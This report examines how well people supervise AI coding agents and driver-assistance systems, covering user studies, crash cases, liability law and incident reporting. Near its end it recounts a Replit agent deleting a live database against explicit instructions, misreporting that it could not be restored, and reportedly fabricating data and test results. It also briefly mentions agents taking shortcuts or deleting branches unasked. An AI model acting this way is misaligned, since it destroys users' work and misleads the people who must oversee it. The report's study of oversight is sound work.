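In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) compared how well people thought they had checked an agent's work with how well they had actually checked it. Thirty-six people with at least basic Python skills each completed six short programming tasks with a coding agent. In two tasks, the agent's code was correct. In two, it failed an automatic check, and a comment pointed to the fault. In the other two, it passed the check but had a silent defect that broke one of the task's requirements.

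Before handing in the code, the participants could read, run and edit it, and could question the agent. The instructions warned them that the check covered only basic functions. They still resolved only 28 of 71 silent defects (39 percent).

In one task, for example, the agent had to add up a customer's charges and subtract any refunds, but its code ignored refunds. Neither rerunning the supplied example nor testing a cancelled charge would reveal the error. To catch it, a participant had to read the relevant lines, or think to test a charge with an equal refund and notice that the total was not zero. Dissanayake and colleagues traced how far each attempt got, and the 43 failures divide as follows.

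| Where the checking broke down | Failures |
|---|---|
| The participant ran only the required check | 6 |
| The participant made only general checks, such as rerunning the example | 23 |
| The participant tested a plausible risk, but the wrong one | 5 |
| A test exposed the defect, but the participant misread the result | 5 |
| The participant recognized the defect but did not fix it | 4 |

In 37 of the 43 failures, the participant had done some checking beyond the minimum. Most of these participants did not work out what could be wrong with this particular code. In Passi and Singh's terms, they lacked knowledge, although they had control of the code and as much time as they wanted. Some asked the agent to check its own work, which adds no independent judgment.

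Participants rarely suspected that they had missed anything. In 34 of the 43 failures (79 percent), they rated their confidence that the code met all the requirements at 4 or 5 out of 5. In the first round of tasks, average confidence was almost as high when they failed (4.12) as when they succeeded (4.30). A developer would therefore learn very little by asking users whether they had checked the agent's work properly.

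The time people spent on a task was a better sign of whether they resolved the defect. They averaged 10.8 minutes on tasks where they resolved it and 5.8 minutes on tasks where they did not, though some of the difference must be the time it takes to fix a defect after finding it. Programming skill seemed to help. Beginners resolved 17 percent of the silent defects, intermediate programmers 39 percent and advanced programmers 57 percent, but there were only six beginners and seven advanced programmers. Experience with AI agents made no measurable difference.

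Between the two rounds, the participants saw how their first three solutions had done. Their success with silent defects then rose from 28 to 51 percent. They did not check more often in the second round, but they targeted their checks better and read the results more accurately. Some of the improvement may have come from practice or from suspicion, since one participant concluded that the questions might contain a trap. Their confidence did not match their results any better than before.

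Seeing the agent fail appeared to make participants more alert, but only briefly. They resolved 12 of 24 silent defects (50 percent) that came immediately after a task in which the agent had visibly failed, but only 1 of 11 (9 percent) when one correct task came in between. If alertness fades that fast, people supervising an agent that usually works will rarely be alert.

The 9 percent figure is shaky, however, because it comes from six people, and Dissanayake and colleagues call the result suggestive. It is also oddly low. Participants who met the silent defect before the visible failure resolved it about 40 percent of the time, so if the alarm had merely worn off, the rate should have returned to about that level. Perhaps the correct task actively reassured people, or perhaps those six were unlucky or less skilled. Task difficulty also varied widely, with success rates from 8 to 75 percent,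 though the difference between 50 and 9 percent remained after adjusting for this.

Real work could be harder to supervise than these tasks, because a third of them contained a hidden defect, far more than a good agent would produce, and people find rare faults harder to spot. It could also be easier, because the participants did not know the code beforehand and had no use for it afterwards. One said the stakes felt low and that more serious work would get more checking.

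### When a supervisor helps

Some of the most favorable evidence concerns agents that use a web browser. For *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents*, Tang, Chen and colleagues (2025) built 16 websites, each with one design meant to manipulate visitors, such as a consent box ticked in advance or a confusingly worded question. Each of 22 people did the tasks on eight of the sites alone and supervised OpenAI's browser agent, Operator, on the other eight. To supervise it, they watched a recording of the agent at work. Letting the recording play counted as approval, and skipping the task counted as an objection.

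In 10 of the 16 tasks, people were less likely to fall for the manipulation when they supervised the agent, according to the paper's table of results, although the paper states that this happened in 14. Supervisors did worse in 2 tasks, and in the other 4 everyone avoided the manipulation either way. Some improvements were large. The share of people who avoided the pre-ticked box rose from 33 to 80 percent, and for the confusing question it rose from 45 to 82 percent.

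These figures compare a person supervising an agent with a person working alone. Measuring what the supervisor contributes would require comparing the pair with the agent alone. In an earlier phase of the study, Operator alone avoided 11 of the 16 manipulations and stopped to ask the user about the other 5. On the 11 tasks that Operator could handle, at least 91 percent of supervised attempts avoided the manipulation, but this may be mostly due to the agent.

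The other five tasks are a better test of the user because the agent left the decision to them. Users made the safe choice in 25 to 82 percent of cases, depending on the task. The average was only 54 percent, though that was higher than the 33 percent for people working alone. By stopping to ask, the agent may have drawn users' attention to a choice they would otherwise have clicked past. These averages are rough because each task had only around a dozen people or fewer.

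Supervisors often avoided trouble without recognizing it. They abandoned a task when the agent did something unexpected, such as failing to scroll through the terms and conditions. This is a sensible precaution, but people in an experiment lose nothing by quitting because they don't need the purchase. Every website Tang and colleagues tested contained a manipulation, so they could not measure how often such caution would stop a harmless task.

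People also noticed less when they supervised the agent, reporting nothing manipulative in 66 percent of those tasks, compared with 59 percent of the tasks they did themselves. Several ignored everything on the page except the product the agent had picked. Thirteen of the 22 participants said they had to guess why the agent made its choices.

### Interrupting instead of approving

Experienced users of Claude Code turn off step-by-step approval about twice as often as beginners, but they also interrupt the agent more often, in around 9 percent of turns compared with 5 percent for beginners. A turn is the work the agent does between receiving an instruction and stopping. Anthropic sees the extra interruptions as a sign of active monitoring. If people who stopped approving each step had also stopped watching, interruptions should have fallen.

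Part of the rise in interruptions may come simply from switching off the prompts, though. A user who receives prompts can stop the agent by refusing one, but once she switches them off, she can stop it only by interrupting. A fair comparison would therefore count both refusals and interruptions.

Suppose a turn produces five prompts and a beginner refuses each with a probability of 3 percent. She then has about a 14 percent chance (1 − 0.97⁵) of refusing at least one. She also interrupts 5 percent of turns, so she intervenes in up to 19 percent of them. A user who gets no prompts and interrupts 9 percent of turns intervenes about half as often. With one prompt per turn, the two rates would be nearly equal, at 8 and 9 percent. The number of prompts is invented and the refusal rate comes from a later period, but the example shows that interruptions can nearly double while people intervene less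 overall.

Less intervention doesn't necessarily mean worse supervision, either. Between August and December 2025, Claude Code's success rate on Anthropic staff's hardest tasks doubled, while their average number of interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3. A better agent would produce that pattern even if its supervisors were as attentive as before.

Anthropic found that Claude Code stops to ask questions more often than people interrupt it, and that it asks more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. In about 35 percent of these stops it offered the user a choice between approaches, and in 11 percent it asked for approval before acting. These questions mean users don't have to notice every problem themselves, but they help only when the agent detects its own uncertainty. In the fruit fly laboratory, the agent took its shortcut without asking anyone.

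Interrupting an agent works better for mistakes that unfold slowly. In the survey by Wu and colleagues, 65 percent of developers said they step in because the agent has misunderstood the task or is heading in the wrong direction, 51 percent because it has changed more than they asked, and only 34 percent because it is about to run a risky or destructive command. A user may have minutes to notice a wrong approach and can usually undo it, but a command that erases a customer database can finish before the user presses Escape.

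A prompt, by contrast, blocks the command until the user answers. An experienced user who switches prompts off gives up that chance to stop sudden, irreversible damage but gains time to follow where the work is going. How much protection she loses depends on how well she was reading the prompts. She loses almost nothing if she was catching 5 percent of dangerous commands, like Anthropic's testers late in a session, but a great deal if she was catching 60 percent, like Yan's participants. An interruption rate of 9 percent doesn't show which kind of user she was.

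## Who answers for a failure when a human was nominally in charge?

Suppose the agent working on the online shop erases the customer database with a command the programmer approved. At least four parties could have prevented it. The model developer trained the model that chose the command. The product maker built the agent around that model, including its prompts, sandbox and default settings. The deploying organization, here the shop's owner, gave the agent access to live data. The user, here the programmer, clicked "approve". One company can be both model developer and product maker, as Anthropic is with Claude Code.

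Each party has a sensible reason to rely on the others. The developer cannot foresee every customer's systems, so it expects product makers to add safeguards. The product maker expects users to read the prompts. The owner relies on having hired a competent programmer and bought a well-known product. The programmer assumes the software would have stopped anything truly dangerous before it reached her screen.

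If everyone reasons this way, four checks can protect the database less well than one. Four independent checkers who each catch half of all dangerous commands let about 6 percent through (0.5⁴). If each relaxes because of the others and catches only a fifth, about 41 percent get through (0.8⁴). A single checker who catches 80 percent would let 20 percent through.

### Expecting someone else to act

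People feel less obliged to act when others could act too, a tendency psychologists call diffusion of responsibility. John Darley and Bibb Latané demonstrated it in *Bystander Intervention in Emergencies* (1968). Students sat in separate rooms and talked over an intercom, and a recording made it sound as if one of the speakers was having a seizure. The experimenters varied how many other people each student believed were listening.

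| Bystanders, including the student | Students who sought help before the seizure ended | Chance that at least one bystander would |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 85% | 85% |
| 2 | 62% | 86% |
| 5 | 31% | 84% |

The last column is a calculation that assumes every bystander behaves like the students and decides independently. If so, extra bystanders don't help the victim, because each one makes the others less likely to act. The experiment had only 52 students, and a stranger's seizure is very different from a routine check of someone's work.

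*Lean Back or Lean In?* (2023) examined quality inspection, a task closer to supervising an agent. Cymek, Truckenbrodt and Onnasch had 42 people search images of circuit boards for defects. Half worked alone, and half believed they were checking boards that a robot had already inspected. The people paired with the robot found an average of 3.3 of the defects it had missed, while those working alone found 4.2 of the same defects. Both groups searched about as much of each board and reported similar effort, so the people paired with the robot seem to have looked without paying full attention.

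This result is relevant to Anthropic's test of dangerous commands, in which the testers and the classifier together would have caught 89.6 percent. That figure combines their separate judgments. A user who knows that a classifier also checks the commands may read them less carefully, which would bring the combined rate even closer to the 89.0 percent that the classifier caught alone.

### The moral crumple zone

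When several parties could have prevented a failure, people often blame the one who touched the controls last. The anthropologist Madeleine Elish called that person a "moral crumple zone" in a 2019 paper of the same name. Just as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside, the human operator absorbs the blame, which protects the reputation of the technology and its makers.

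Elish drew on older accidents, including the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979. Much of the blame fell on the plant's operators, who had failed to notice that a valve was stuck open. But a light on their panel showed only that the system had signaled the valve to close, and they took it to mean that the valve had closed.

A moral crumple zone is a mismatch between how much control a person had and how much blame she takes, so an operator in one may still deserve some blame. Two fatal crashes, one involving a professional supervisor and the other a car owner, show how hard that mismatch can be to judge.

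### Tempe: the driver pleaded guilty

In March 2018, one of Uber's self-driving test cars killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed her bicycle across a dark road in Tempe. The safety driver, Rafaela Vasquez, had a working steering wheel and brakes. According to the NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), she spent nearly a third of the trip looking down toward her phone, which was streaming a television show. She looked up about a second before impact. An attentive driver would have had two to four seconds to notice Herzberg and start braking in time to avoid the crash.

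Vasquez therefore had more control than the operators at Three Mile Island. But Uber had removed nearly every other protection:

- The software detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before impact but kept changing its mind about what she was. Each time, it discarded the record of her earlier positions. It also could not predict that a pedestrian would cross outside a crosswalk.
- When the software recognized the emergency, 1.2 seconds before impact, it held back the brakes for a second in case of a false alarm. Uber had also designed it not to brake hard if a crash was already unavoidable.
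- Uber had switched off Volvo's own emergency braking because the two systems' radars might interfere with each other.
- About five months earlier, Uber had reduced the crew from two people to one, which allowed it to run more cars. The remaining operator also took over the job of logging unusual events on a tablet.
- Cameras filmed the operators, but managers rarely checked the footage. The NTSB found no evidence that anyone had reviewed Vasquez's before the crash.

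The NTSB named Vasquez's failure to watch the road as the probable cause and Uber's poor risk assessment and oversight as contributing factors. It also described her long distraction as a typical effect of automation complacency, so Uber should have expected it. In the 11 months before the crash, Uber had caught 18 operators breaking its phone rule, and it fired half of them.

Prosecutors treated the driver and the company differently. Polk (2019), the chief prosecutor of a neighboring county, wrote in a March letter that there was "no basis for criminal liability" for Uber, but gave no reasons. Prosecutors charged Vasquez, the driver, with negligent homicide. NHPR's *Backup driver of an autonomous Uber pleads guilty to endangerment* (2023) reports that she pleaded guilty to the lesser offense of endangerment in July 2023 and received three years of supervised probation. Her lawyers said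 she had been looking at a work messaging program while the show played on another phone. They argued that Uber should share the blame because it had put her in the car alone.

Uber still faced some consequences. It settled with Herzberg's family, according to Fortune (2019), and ended its tests in Arizona. When it resumed testing in Pittsburgh in December 2018, it put two people in each car again and used cameras that alerted the driver and a supervisor when the driver looked away for several seconds. Uber also found that its September 2018 software would have started braking more than four seconds before the impact and prevented the crash. Within about six months, its engineers had fixed a weakness that put pedestrians at risk, and operators had told investigators that they routinely met people crossing outside crosswalks.

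Tempe only partly fits Elish's idea. Vasquez had real control and misused it, but the criminal case put all the legal guilt on her, the person with the least say over how the tests were run.

### Key Largo: the jury blamed both

In April 2019, George McGee was driving his Tesla on Autopilot near his home in Key Largo, Florida. He had pressed the accelerator to reach 62 mph, overriding the system's 45 mph limit for that road, when he dropped his phone and bent down to find it. The car ran through an intersection and hit a parked SUV, killing 22-year-old Naibel Benavides Leon and badly injuring her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo.

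McGee never denied his part in the crash. He testified that it was his job to watch for stop signs, even with Autopilot on. But the plaintiffs, Angulo and the estate of Benavides Leon, said he also thought the car would stop for a parked vehicle.

The evidence about Tesla appears in a pretrial ruling, the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Florida's *Omnibus Order on Motion for Summary Judgment and Daubert Motions* (2025). In the three months he owned the car, McGee received 23 "strikeouts", in which Autopilot shut him out for inattention. He often pulled over, shifted into park and back into drive, and turned Autopilot on again. One strikeout came earlier on the day of the crash. Tesla recorded all this but neither gave him more training nor significantly restricted his use. Its manual reserved automatic steering for highways and other limited-access roads, but the software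 let him use it on a two-lane country road. The car also detected the stop sign, the parked SUV and a pedestrian but did not warn him about them.

Tesla had a reasonable defense too. The plaintiffs' own experts conceded that McGee might have reached for his phone in a car without Autopilot, and that switching Autopilot off would not have kept him from speeding. But one of them, Mary Cummings, thought that the changes Tesla made in a later recall would "probably" have prevented the crash by suspending McGee from using Autopilot that day.

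In August 2025, a jury assigned 67 percent of the fault to McGee and 33 percent to Tesla. Autoblog's *Tesla Fails to Overturn $243 Million Verdict in Fatal Autopilot Crash* reports that Tesla was to pay compensatory damages of $19.5 million to the estate and $23.1 million to Angulo, plus $200 million in punitive damages. McGee had already settled with the plaintiffs. Tesla had turned down a $60 million settlement, according to Electrek (2026).

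The trial judge upheld the verdict in February 2026, finding that the evidence "more than supports" it (Insurance Journal, 2026). Tesla appealed, and the U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2026), which supports the company, lists the case as pending. According to 凤凰网's *Model S自动驾驶致路人死亡 特斯拉被判赔2.4亿美元！三州总检察长要求撤销判决* (2026), a Chinese news report, the attorneys general of Florida, Alabama and Georgia want the court to overturn the verdict or at least limit the punitive damages to three times the compensatory damages. The Washington Legal Foundation (2026), a free-enterprise law group, wants no punitive damages or, failing that, no more than the amount of the compensatory damages.

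| Result of the appeal | Punitive damages | Total |
|---|---|---|
| The verdict stands | $200 million | $242.6 million |
| Punitive damages are three times the compensation | $127.8 million | $170.4 million |
| Punitive damages equal the compensation | $42.6 million | $85.2 million |
| No punitive damages | $0 | $42.6 million |
| The court overturns the whole verdict | $0 | $0 |

The foundation argues that courts should not punish a manufacturer that met industry standards, worked to reduce misuse, or was less at fault than someone else. The last argument matters most for supervised products. At Level 2, the driver is by definition responsible for watching the road, so a jury will often give an inattentive driver most of the blame. If that ruled out punitive damages, naming a human supervisor would protect the manufacturer from them in many cases where supervision fails.

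McGee was less of a moral crumple zone than Vasquez. The jury assigned him most of the fault but also held the company responsible for letting him carry on after 23 strikeouts. However, the two cases had different legal standards. Prosecutors must prove a crime beyond reasonable doubt, while the Florida plaintiffs had to show that a defective product contributed to the harm. Comparing the cases is therefore weak evidence of whether courts have grown stricter with manufacturers.

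### How agent products assign the role

Companies that sell agents put users in charge both in their contracts and in their public assurances, such as OpenAI's "always in control". OpenAI's December 2024 terms of use for individuals required users to check output for accuracy, with human review where appropriate, before using or sharing it. The US version also capped OpenAI's liability at the greater of $100 or what the customer had paid for the service over the previous year. A user whose agent caused a $50,000 loss might therefore be able to claim little from the company, even if the agent's design was at fault.

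Such terms can hold users responsible, as supervisors, for actions the product gave them no chance to refuse. ChatGPT's agent mode took such actions in its browser when Michael and Roesner tested it. Passi and Singh warn that people may remain formally accountable for an agent's work while losing sight of how it made its decisions.

A contract between a company and its user generally does not bind anyone else. The shop's customers never accepted the agent's terms, just as Benavides Leon had not agreed to Tesla's warnings. The customers can sue the shop, whose owner may then try to recover the money from the product maker, but the cap may limit the amount.

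Courts have begun to decide who pays when an organization's AI misleads an outsider. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a chatbot had given a passenger wrong information about bereavement fares, and the airline suggested that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions. A small-claims tribunal in British Columbia rejected this and ordered the airline to pay about 800 Canadian dollars. The ruling does not bind other courts, and the chatbot only answered questions, but the tribunal's reasoning would apply at least as well to an agent that issues refunds or deletes records. The ruling covers only the deploying organization's duty to its customer, not whether the deployer can pass the loss on to the company that built the system.

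### What the law asks of a human overseer

The EU's AI Act regulates supervision directly, but only for systems it classifies as high-risk, such as those used in hiring or credit scoring. Article 14 requires the provider to design the system so that people can oversee it effectively. Those people must be able to understand its limits, interpret its output, stay aware that they may trust it too much, override it and stop it. These requirements resemble Passi and Singh's four conditions. Article 26 requires the deploying organization to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support.

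The Act originally set August 2, 2026 as the start date for most of these duties. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed postponing them, to December 2, 2027 at the latest for uses such as hiring and to August 2, 2028 for AI built into regulated products. A coding agent for an online shop would normally fall outside both articles, but an agent that ranked the shop's job applicants would usually fall within them.

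The legal scholar Ben Green argues that rules like these can make matters worse. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), he examined 41 such policies and found that people mostly can't do the oversight expected of them. By assuming that people can, the policies make it easier for governments to adopt flawed algorithms and for agencies and vendors to avoid accountability. Green would reverse the burden of proof, so that before adopting an algorithm, an agency would have to show that it suits the task and that people can oversee it as planned, then give the public a chance to review that evidence.

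Defenders of human oversight can reply that naming a responsible person gives someone the authority to stop a bad system. Without a named overseer, an employee who sees an agent ranking applicants unfairly may think it is none of her business. If she is the named overseer, she can ask her employer for training and time, and cite Article 26 if it refuses. Naming her also counters diffusion of responsibility, because she can no longer assume the duty belongs to somebody else.

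That reply works only if the authority is real. The EDPS, the EU's data protection supervisor, warns that operators may hesitate to overrule a system because they fear the consequences if the system was right. It also describes the algorithm that England's exams regulator used to standardize grades in 2020, which gave about 40 percent of students lower grades than their teachers had predicted. An outside advisory group had no power to change how the regulator used the algorithm.

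Green's criticism applies more to a rule that only requires a human to be present than to Article 14, which also puts duties on the provider. But Article 14 doesn't require overseers to catch any minimum share of errors, and a provider could satisfy much of it with a stop button, warnings and a good manual. Neither article helps people who buy an agent for themselves, since they have no employer to give them training or time to oversee it.

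### Who has reason to fix the design?

If the user bears the blame, the company that could fix the product has less financial reason to do so. Suppose a $5 million design change would prevent ten accidents that each cost $2 million, for a net saving of $15 million. A company that pays none of the accident costs saves nothing by making the change, and a company that pays 10 percent saves $2 million, which is less than the change costs. At 33 percent, the share of fault that the jury assigned to Tesla, the company saves $6.6 million and should make the change. Users who bear the remaining costs would benefit from a safer design, but they cannot change the software.

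Companies can have other reasons to act. Uber changed its testing after a public death, a settlement and an order from Arizona's governor to suspend its tests. Tesla's recall followed an investigation by the national road safety regulator, which had concluded that Autopilot's controls did not do enough to keep drivers attentive. In both cases the pressure came after people had died, and a user who loses her files without publicity puts much less pressure on a company.

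A deploying organization can also press for improvements, because it chooses the product and may be able to negotiate the contract. A shop that has to compensate its customers has good reason to demand an agent that cannot reach the live database. The EDPS adds that the system itself should have safeguards against use beyond its intended function, because it is not enough for operators to know its limits. Only the companies that build and configure the system can provide these safeguards.

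The EU is moving more of the cost to manufacturers. Its revised Product Liability Directive, which member states must apply to products sold from December 9, 2026, counts software as a product. People harmed by a defective product can claim compensation without proving negligence, and the manufacturer cannot exclude this liability by contract. The manufacturer owes an injured person the same compensation even if a third party, such as an inattentive user, contributed to the harm. But the directive covers only harm to individuals and excludes data used for professional purposes, so the shop's owner could not use it to claim for the lost database.

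Heavy liability could also do harm. The Washington Legal Foundation argues that large awards discourage companies from developing technology that makes roads safer. Its brief groups automatic emergency braking with lane centering, though only emergency braking has a demonstrated safety benefit. Delaying lane centering, a convenience feature, would lead to fewer deaths than delaying emergency braking, so courts have reason to treat them differently.

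Liability could also discourage companies from monitoring their users. The plaintiffs could cite 23 strikeouts because Tesla had recorded them. A company that expects such records to be used against it may prefer not to keep them, unless the law also penalizes it for failing to monitor users.

### Would users stop being careful?

The opposite worry is that users will grow careless if the manufacturer always pays. Economists call this moral hazard, and some evidence supports the worry. In *Accountability and Automation Bias* (2000), Skitka, Mosier and Burdick had students use an automated aid in a flight simulation. Students who expected to justify their overall performance or the accuracy of their decisions were misled by the aid's mistakes less often than those who did not. Expecting to answer for a result can evidently make people check a machine more carefully, at least during a short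 experiment.

But drivers already have a much stronger reason to pay attention than a possible lawsuit. McGee and the Ford drivers who hit stationary vehicles with BlueCruise on could have died, and that danger did not keep them attentive. Legal blame probably won't prevent many lapses that fear of death does not, so removing some of it should cause few additional lapses of the kind drivers don't consciously choose.

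Liability has more influence over deliberate choices. Vasquez chose to have a show playing, and a programmer chooses whether to switch off permission prompts or connect an agent to a live database. The programmer also has less to lose when the damage falls on others, such as the shop's customers, so moral hazard is most plausible where an agent can harm outsiders.

Dividing fault can give both the user and the company a reason to be careful. The Florida jury assigned McGee two-thirds of the responsibility, and he had settled separately, so Tesla's liability did not excuse him. With AI agents, a court could hold the user responsible for switching off safeguards against clear advice, and the product maker for a prompt that few people could have understood. To divide fault this way, the court would need evidence of what a reasonable user catches. In Anthropic's test, 86 percent of professional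 testers approved a clearly dangerous command, which would make it hard to argue that a programmer who did the same had been unusually careless.

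## Which failures get reported, and who learns of them?

A court can't divide the blame for a failure, and a company can't fix its cause, until they know about it. US regulators require carmakers to report serious crashes involving Level 2 driver-assistance systems, and five years of those reports show how much such a requirement reveals and misses. AI agents' ordinary failures aren't covered by a comparable requirement, so outsiders mostly learn of the ones that users complain about in public.

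### Which crashes count

The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road safety regulator, issued its Standing General Order in 2021. The current version, NHTSA's *Third Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2025), requires a manufacturer to report a Level 2 crash on a public road if it meets both of these conditions:

- The system was on at some point between 30 seconds before the crash and the end of it. A failed attempt to switch the system on also counts.
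- The crash killed someone, sent someone to a hospital, set off an airbag, or involved a vehicle hitting a pedestrian, cyclist or other vulnerable road user.

The 30-second window allows for the handover between car and driver. Suppose the automation steers toward a barrier and the driver grabs the wheel a second before impact, switching the automation off. A rule that counted only systems in use at the moment of impact would treat this as an ordinary crash by a human driver.

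The manufacturer must report a crash within five days of receiving notice of it. Notice can come from any source, including a news story or a lawsuit, and the manufacturer must report even if it has not verified the claim. A late or false report can cost it up to $27,874 per day.

NHTSA loosened the order in June 2025. Manufacturers previously had one day to report a crash that killed or hospitalized someone or involved a vulnerable road user. They also had to report Level 2 crashes in which a vehicle was towed away, even if nobody was hurt and no airbag deployed. The order now applies the towing criterion only to more highly automated cars, though the NTSB's 2026 report still lists it for Level 2.

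In 2026 NHTSA asked for public comments on its crash-reporting order, received fourteen, and left the order unchanged. In *Agency Information Collection Activities* (2026), the agency rejected a request to drop Level 2 cars from the order altogether, because their crash reports had informed numerous investigations. The order is due to expire in April 2028, and NHTSA plans to turn it into a regulation.

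The public can download most of what manufacturers submit. According to NHTSA's *Standing General Order on Crash Reporting*, the files name the manufacturer and model and give the month, the type of road and what the car hit. A manufacturer may ask NHTSA to withhold three items as business secrets: the software version, whether the car was in conditions it was designed for, and the written account of the crash.

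Senators Edward Markey and Richard Blumenthal write in a letter that Tesla is the only company that regularly redacts these details (Office of Senator Markey, 2026). NHTSA still receives the full reports, but drivers, researchers and other carmakers do not. *Tesla's driver assist faces new pressure after two fatal crashes* (Popa, 2026) describes two deaths in crashes where Teslas with driver assistance on were stationary in live traffic lanes. Tesla redacted the reasons. In November, *Tesla Autopilot or FSD engaged in three more fatal crashes* (Hill and Parkinson, 2026) raised the same concern about redacted records. The public can learn that someone died in such a crash while the automation was on, but not how the crash happened.

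### How Ford found out

The reporting deadline starts only when the manufacturer learns of a crash. Ford learned late of both fatal BlueCruise crashes in early 2024. According to the NTSB, it found out about the San Antonio crash nearly two weeks later, from a post on an online forum that its staff monitor. It learned of the Philadelphia crash about a month later, when NTSB investigators asked about it.

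The car in Philadelphia had automatically called emergency services through the driver's phone. It also sent crash data to Ford, but the data did not include whether BlueCruise was on. Ford's separate programs for collecting driving data did not transmit airbag deployments, so Ford could not reliably use them to identify a serious crash.

Ford therefore depends heavily on people to report crashes. Of the 35 Level 2 reports it filed through December 2025, at least 16 originated with the driver or the driver's representative. Only two list telematics, the data a car transmits to its manufacturer, as the source. One of those two crashes involved an experimental system Ford was testing, and the driver reported the other, according to the report's description. Ford is unlikely to get a report from a driver who has died or fears a lawsuit.

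Ford told NHTSA about both fatal crashes once it knew of them, as the order requires. The order penalizes a manufacturer for failing to report known crashes, but does not require it to build cars that notify it of crashes. In April 2026 the NTSB (2026) asked NHTSA to require new Level 2 cars to notify their manufacturer of every reportable crash. The NTSB can only recommend such a rule, since NHTSA makes the regulations.

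### Why the best detector can look the most dangerous

Through December 2025, Tesla filed 2,439 Level 2 crash reports, about 85 percent of the total. The next two manufacturers filed 99 and 60, and no other filed more than 35. Tesla's cars routinely transmit crash data, and 83 percent of its reports list telematics as the source. The NTSB concluded that crashes involving other manufacturers' Level 2 systems are probably underreported. In the 2023 model year, more than half of new cars from nine other large manufacturers could steer and control their speed at the same time, yet those companies reported very few crashes.

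The invented example below shows how the number of reports can mislead. The two manufacturers' cars cover the same distance on the same kinds of road.

| | Manufacturer A | Manufacturer B |
|---|---|---|
| Reportable crashes | 100 | 400 |
| Share the manufacturer learns of | 90% | 5% |
| Crashes reported | 90 | 20 |

Company A reports four and a half times as many crashes as Company B, although B's cars crash four times as often. If B installed A's telematics, its reports would rise from 20 to 360 even though its cars crashed no more often. A company worried about headlines therefore has a reason not to upgrade its telematics. NHTSA warns that better data can produce higher counts, and it describes the order as an early-warning mechanism rather than a way to compare manufacturers.

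Better detection may not explain all of Tesla's lead, though. Without the reports it attributes to telematics, Tesla would still have about 415, four times as many as the next manufacturer. Its customers may use automation more, or its cars may crash more often per mile. Manufacturers do not have to report how far their cars drive, so no one can tell from the files whether either is true.

Tesla's detection also has gaps. Claims Journal (2025) reported that NHTSA was looking into Tesla reports that had arrived "several months or more" after the crashes. Tesla attributed the delays to a data collection problem, which it said it had fixed. NHTSA followed up that October with formal questions in its *Information Request ID AQ25002-01* (2025). According to the senators' letter, a crash may also destroy the equipment that transmits the data. If so, telematics is most likely to miss some of the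 worst crashes, although police and journalists are most likely to notice those.

### Seven months from a death to a report

An investigation of Tesla's Full Self-Driving (FSD) shows the order both working and failing. Despite its name, FSD is a Level 2 system that the driver must supervise. It relies on cameras, and sun glare, fog or dust can obscure their view. Software is supposed to detect when this happens and warn the driver.

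On November 28, 2023, a Tesla using FSD was involved in a fatal crash in reduced visibility. Tesla reported it on June 27, 2024, and began developing an update to the detection software the next day, according to NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026). The timing suggests, but doesn't prove, that the report or the work of preparing it prompted the update. At the time, manufacturers had to report a death within one day of receiving notice of it. Tesla therefore either took seven months to learn that its software had been on during the crash or missed the deadline by months.

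The reports also let NHTSA see a pattern that a single crash in bright sunlight might not have revealed. NHTSA had reports of four crashes in poor visibility when it opened an investigation in October 2024. By March 2026 it had identified nine, including the fatal one and two that caused injuries. In the crashes it reviewed, the software failed to recognize common conditions that impaired its view, or gave no warning until just before impact.

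The later steps, from finding the cause to verifying a fix, went less well. Tesla concluded that the update might have affected three of the nine crashes if the cars had been running it. In March NHTSA still did not know when Tesla had released the update or which cars had received it. Tesla also said that problems with its internal data and labels had kept it from identifying crashes consistently, which NHTSA believes may have led to underreporting. Any unreported crashes could change the estimate of how much the update helps.

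On March 18, 2026, NHTSA upgraded the case to an engineering analysis, which Just Auto describes as a required step before the agency can pursue a recall. NHTSA estimates that the analysis covers about 3.2 million cars, and it is checking whether six more crashes are related. In July, in *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026), NHTSA asked Tesla for details of every crash in reduced visibility, the distance its cars had driven in each mode, and everything connected with an internal document titled "Radar Saves Us". Tesla had stopped using radar when it moved to cameras alone. NHTSA gave Tesla until September 23 to complete eight of its answers, according to *Memo Granting IR Response Extension Request for EA26002-01* (2026). By early December, three years after the fatal crash, NHTSA had announced neither a recall nor an end to the investigation.

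### One deleted database

An AI agent's failure in July 2025 became public much faster. Jason Lemkin, who runs SaaStr, a community for people in the software business, was building an application with an agent from the company Replit. He had told it not to make any more changes without his permission, but it erased his live database, which held records on about 1,200 executives and a similar number of companies.

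Lemkin noticed because the data disappeared while he was working on the project. When he questioned the agent, it said that it had deleted the data and that he could not restore it. He tried anyway, and it worked. He posted the exchange on X, where it spread widely.

Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, responded publicly within days. The agent had been able to reach live data while developing the application, so Replit began to separate development databases from live ones automatically. Masad also promised easier restoration and a mode for planning with the agent without letting it change anything. News outlets covered the incident, and the AI Incident Database, a public catalogue of harm involving AI, added it.

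Replit announced a fix in less time than Ford took to learn of its first BlueCruise crash. But nearly every step depended on unusual circumstances. The damage was obvious, and the affected customer had a large following and was documenting his project in public. A less prominent customer with the same problem might have received a refund and a private apology, and other users would have learned nothing. It is also uncertain whether Replit's changes worked, because no regulator had to check them.

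Lemkin also said that the agent had covered up bugs by inventing data and reporting false test results. An empty database is obvious, but a user who doesn't check may never discover that a table is full of invented people.

### Where other failures end up

Most agent failures attract no such attention. A user may tell nobody, write to customer support, or file a report in a bug tracker, a list where users and developers record faults. Anthropic and OpenAI maintain public trackers for Claude Code and Codex. Bug reports can be more useful than a viral post because they may include the software version, the exact command and the steps that led to the failure. In 2026, researchers analyzed 290 reports of agents damaging files.

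Even so, 290 is only the number of reports analyzed, and many users with damaged files never report the damage. A user has to notice it, suspect the agent, know that the tracker exists and think reporting it is worth the trouble. Programmers are used to filing such reports. A lawyer whose agent overwrites a contract may just restore yesterday's copy, particularly if she doesn't want her clients to know.

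The companies can find many more failures in their own records, because software can search for those that no user noticed. But each company decides what to look for, which customers' data it may examine and what to publish. For example, one of Anthropic's agents deleted remote branches, and the public knows this only because the company chose to mention it.

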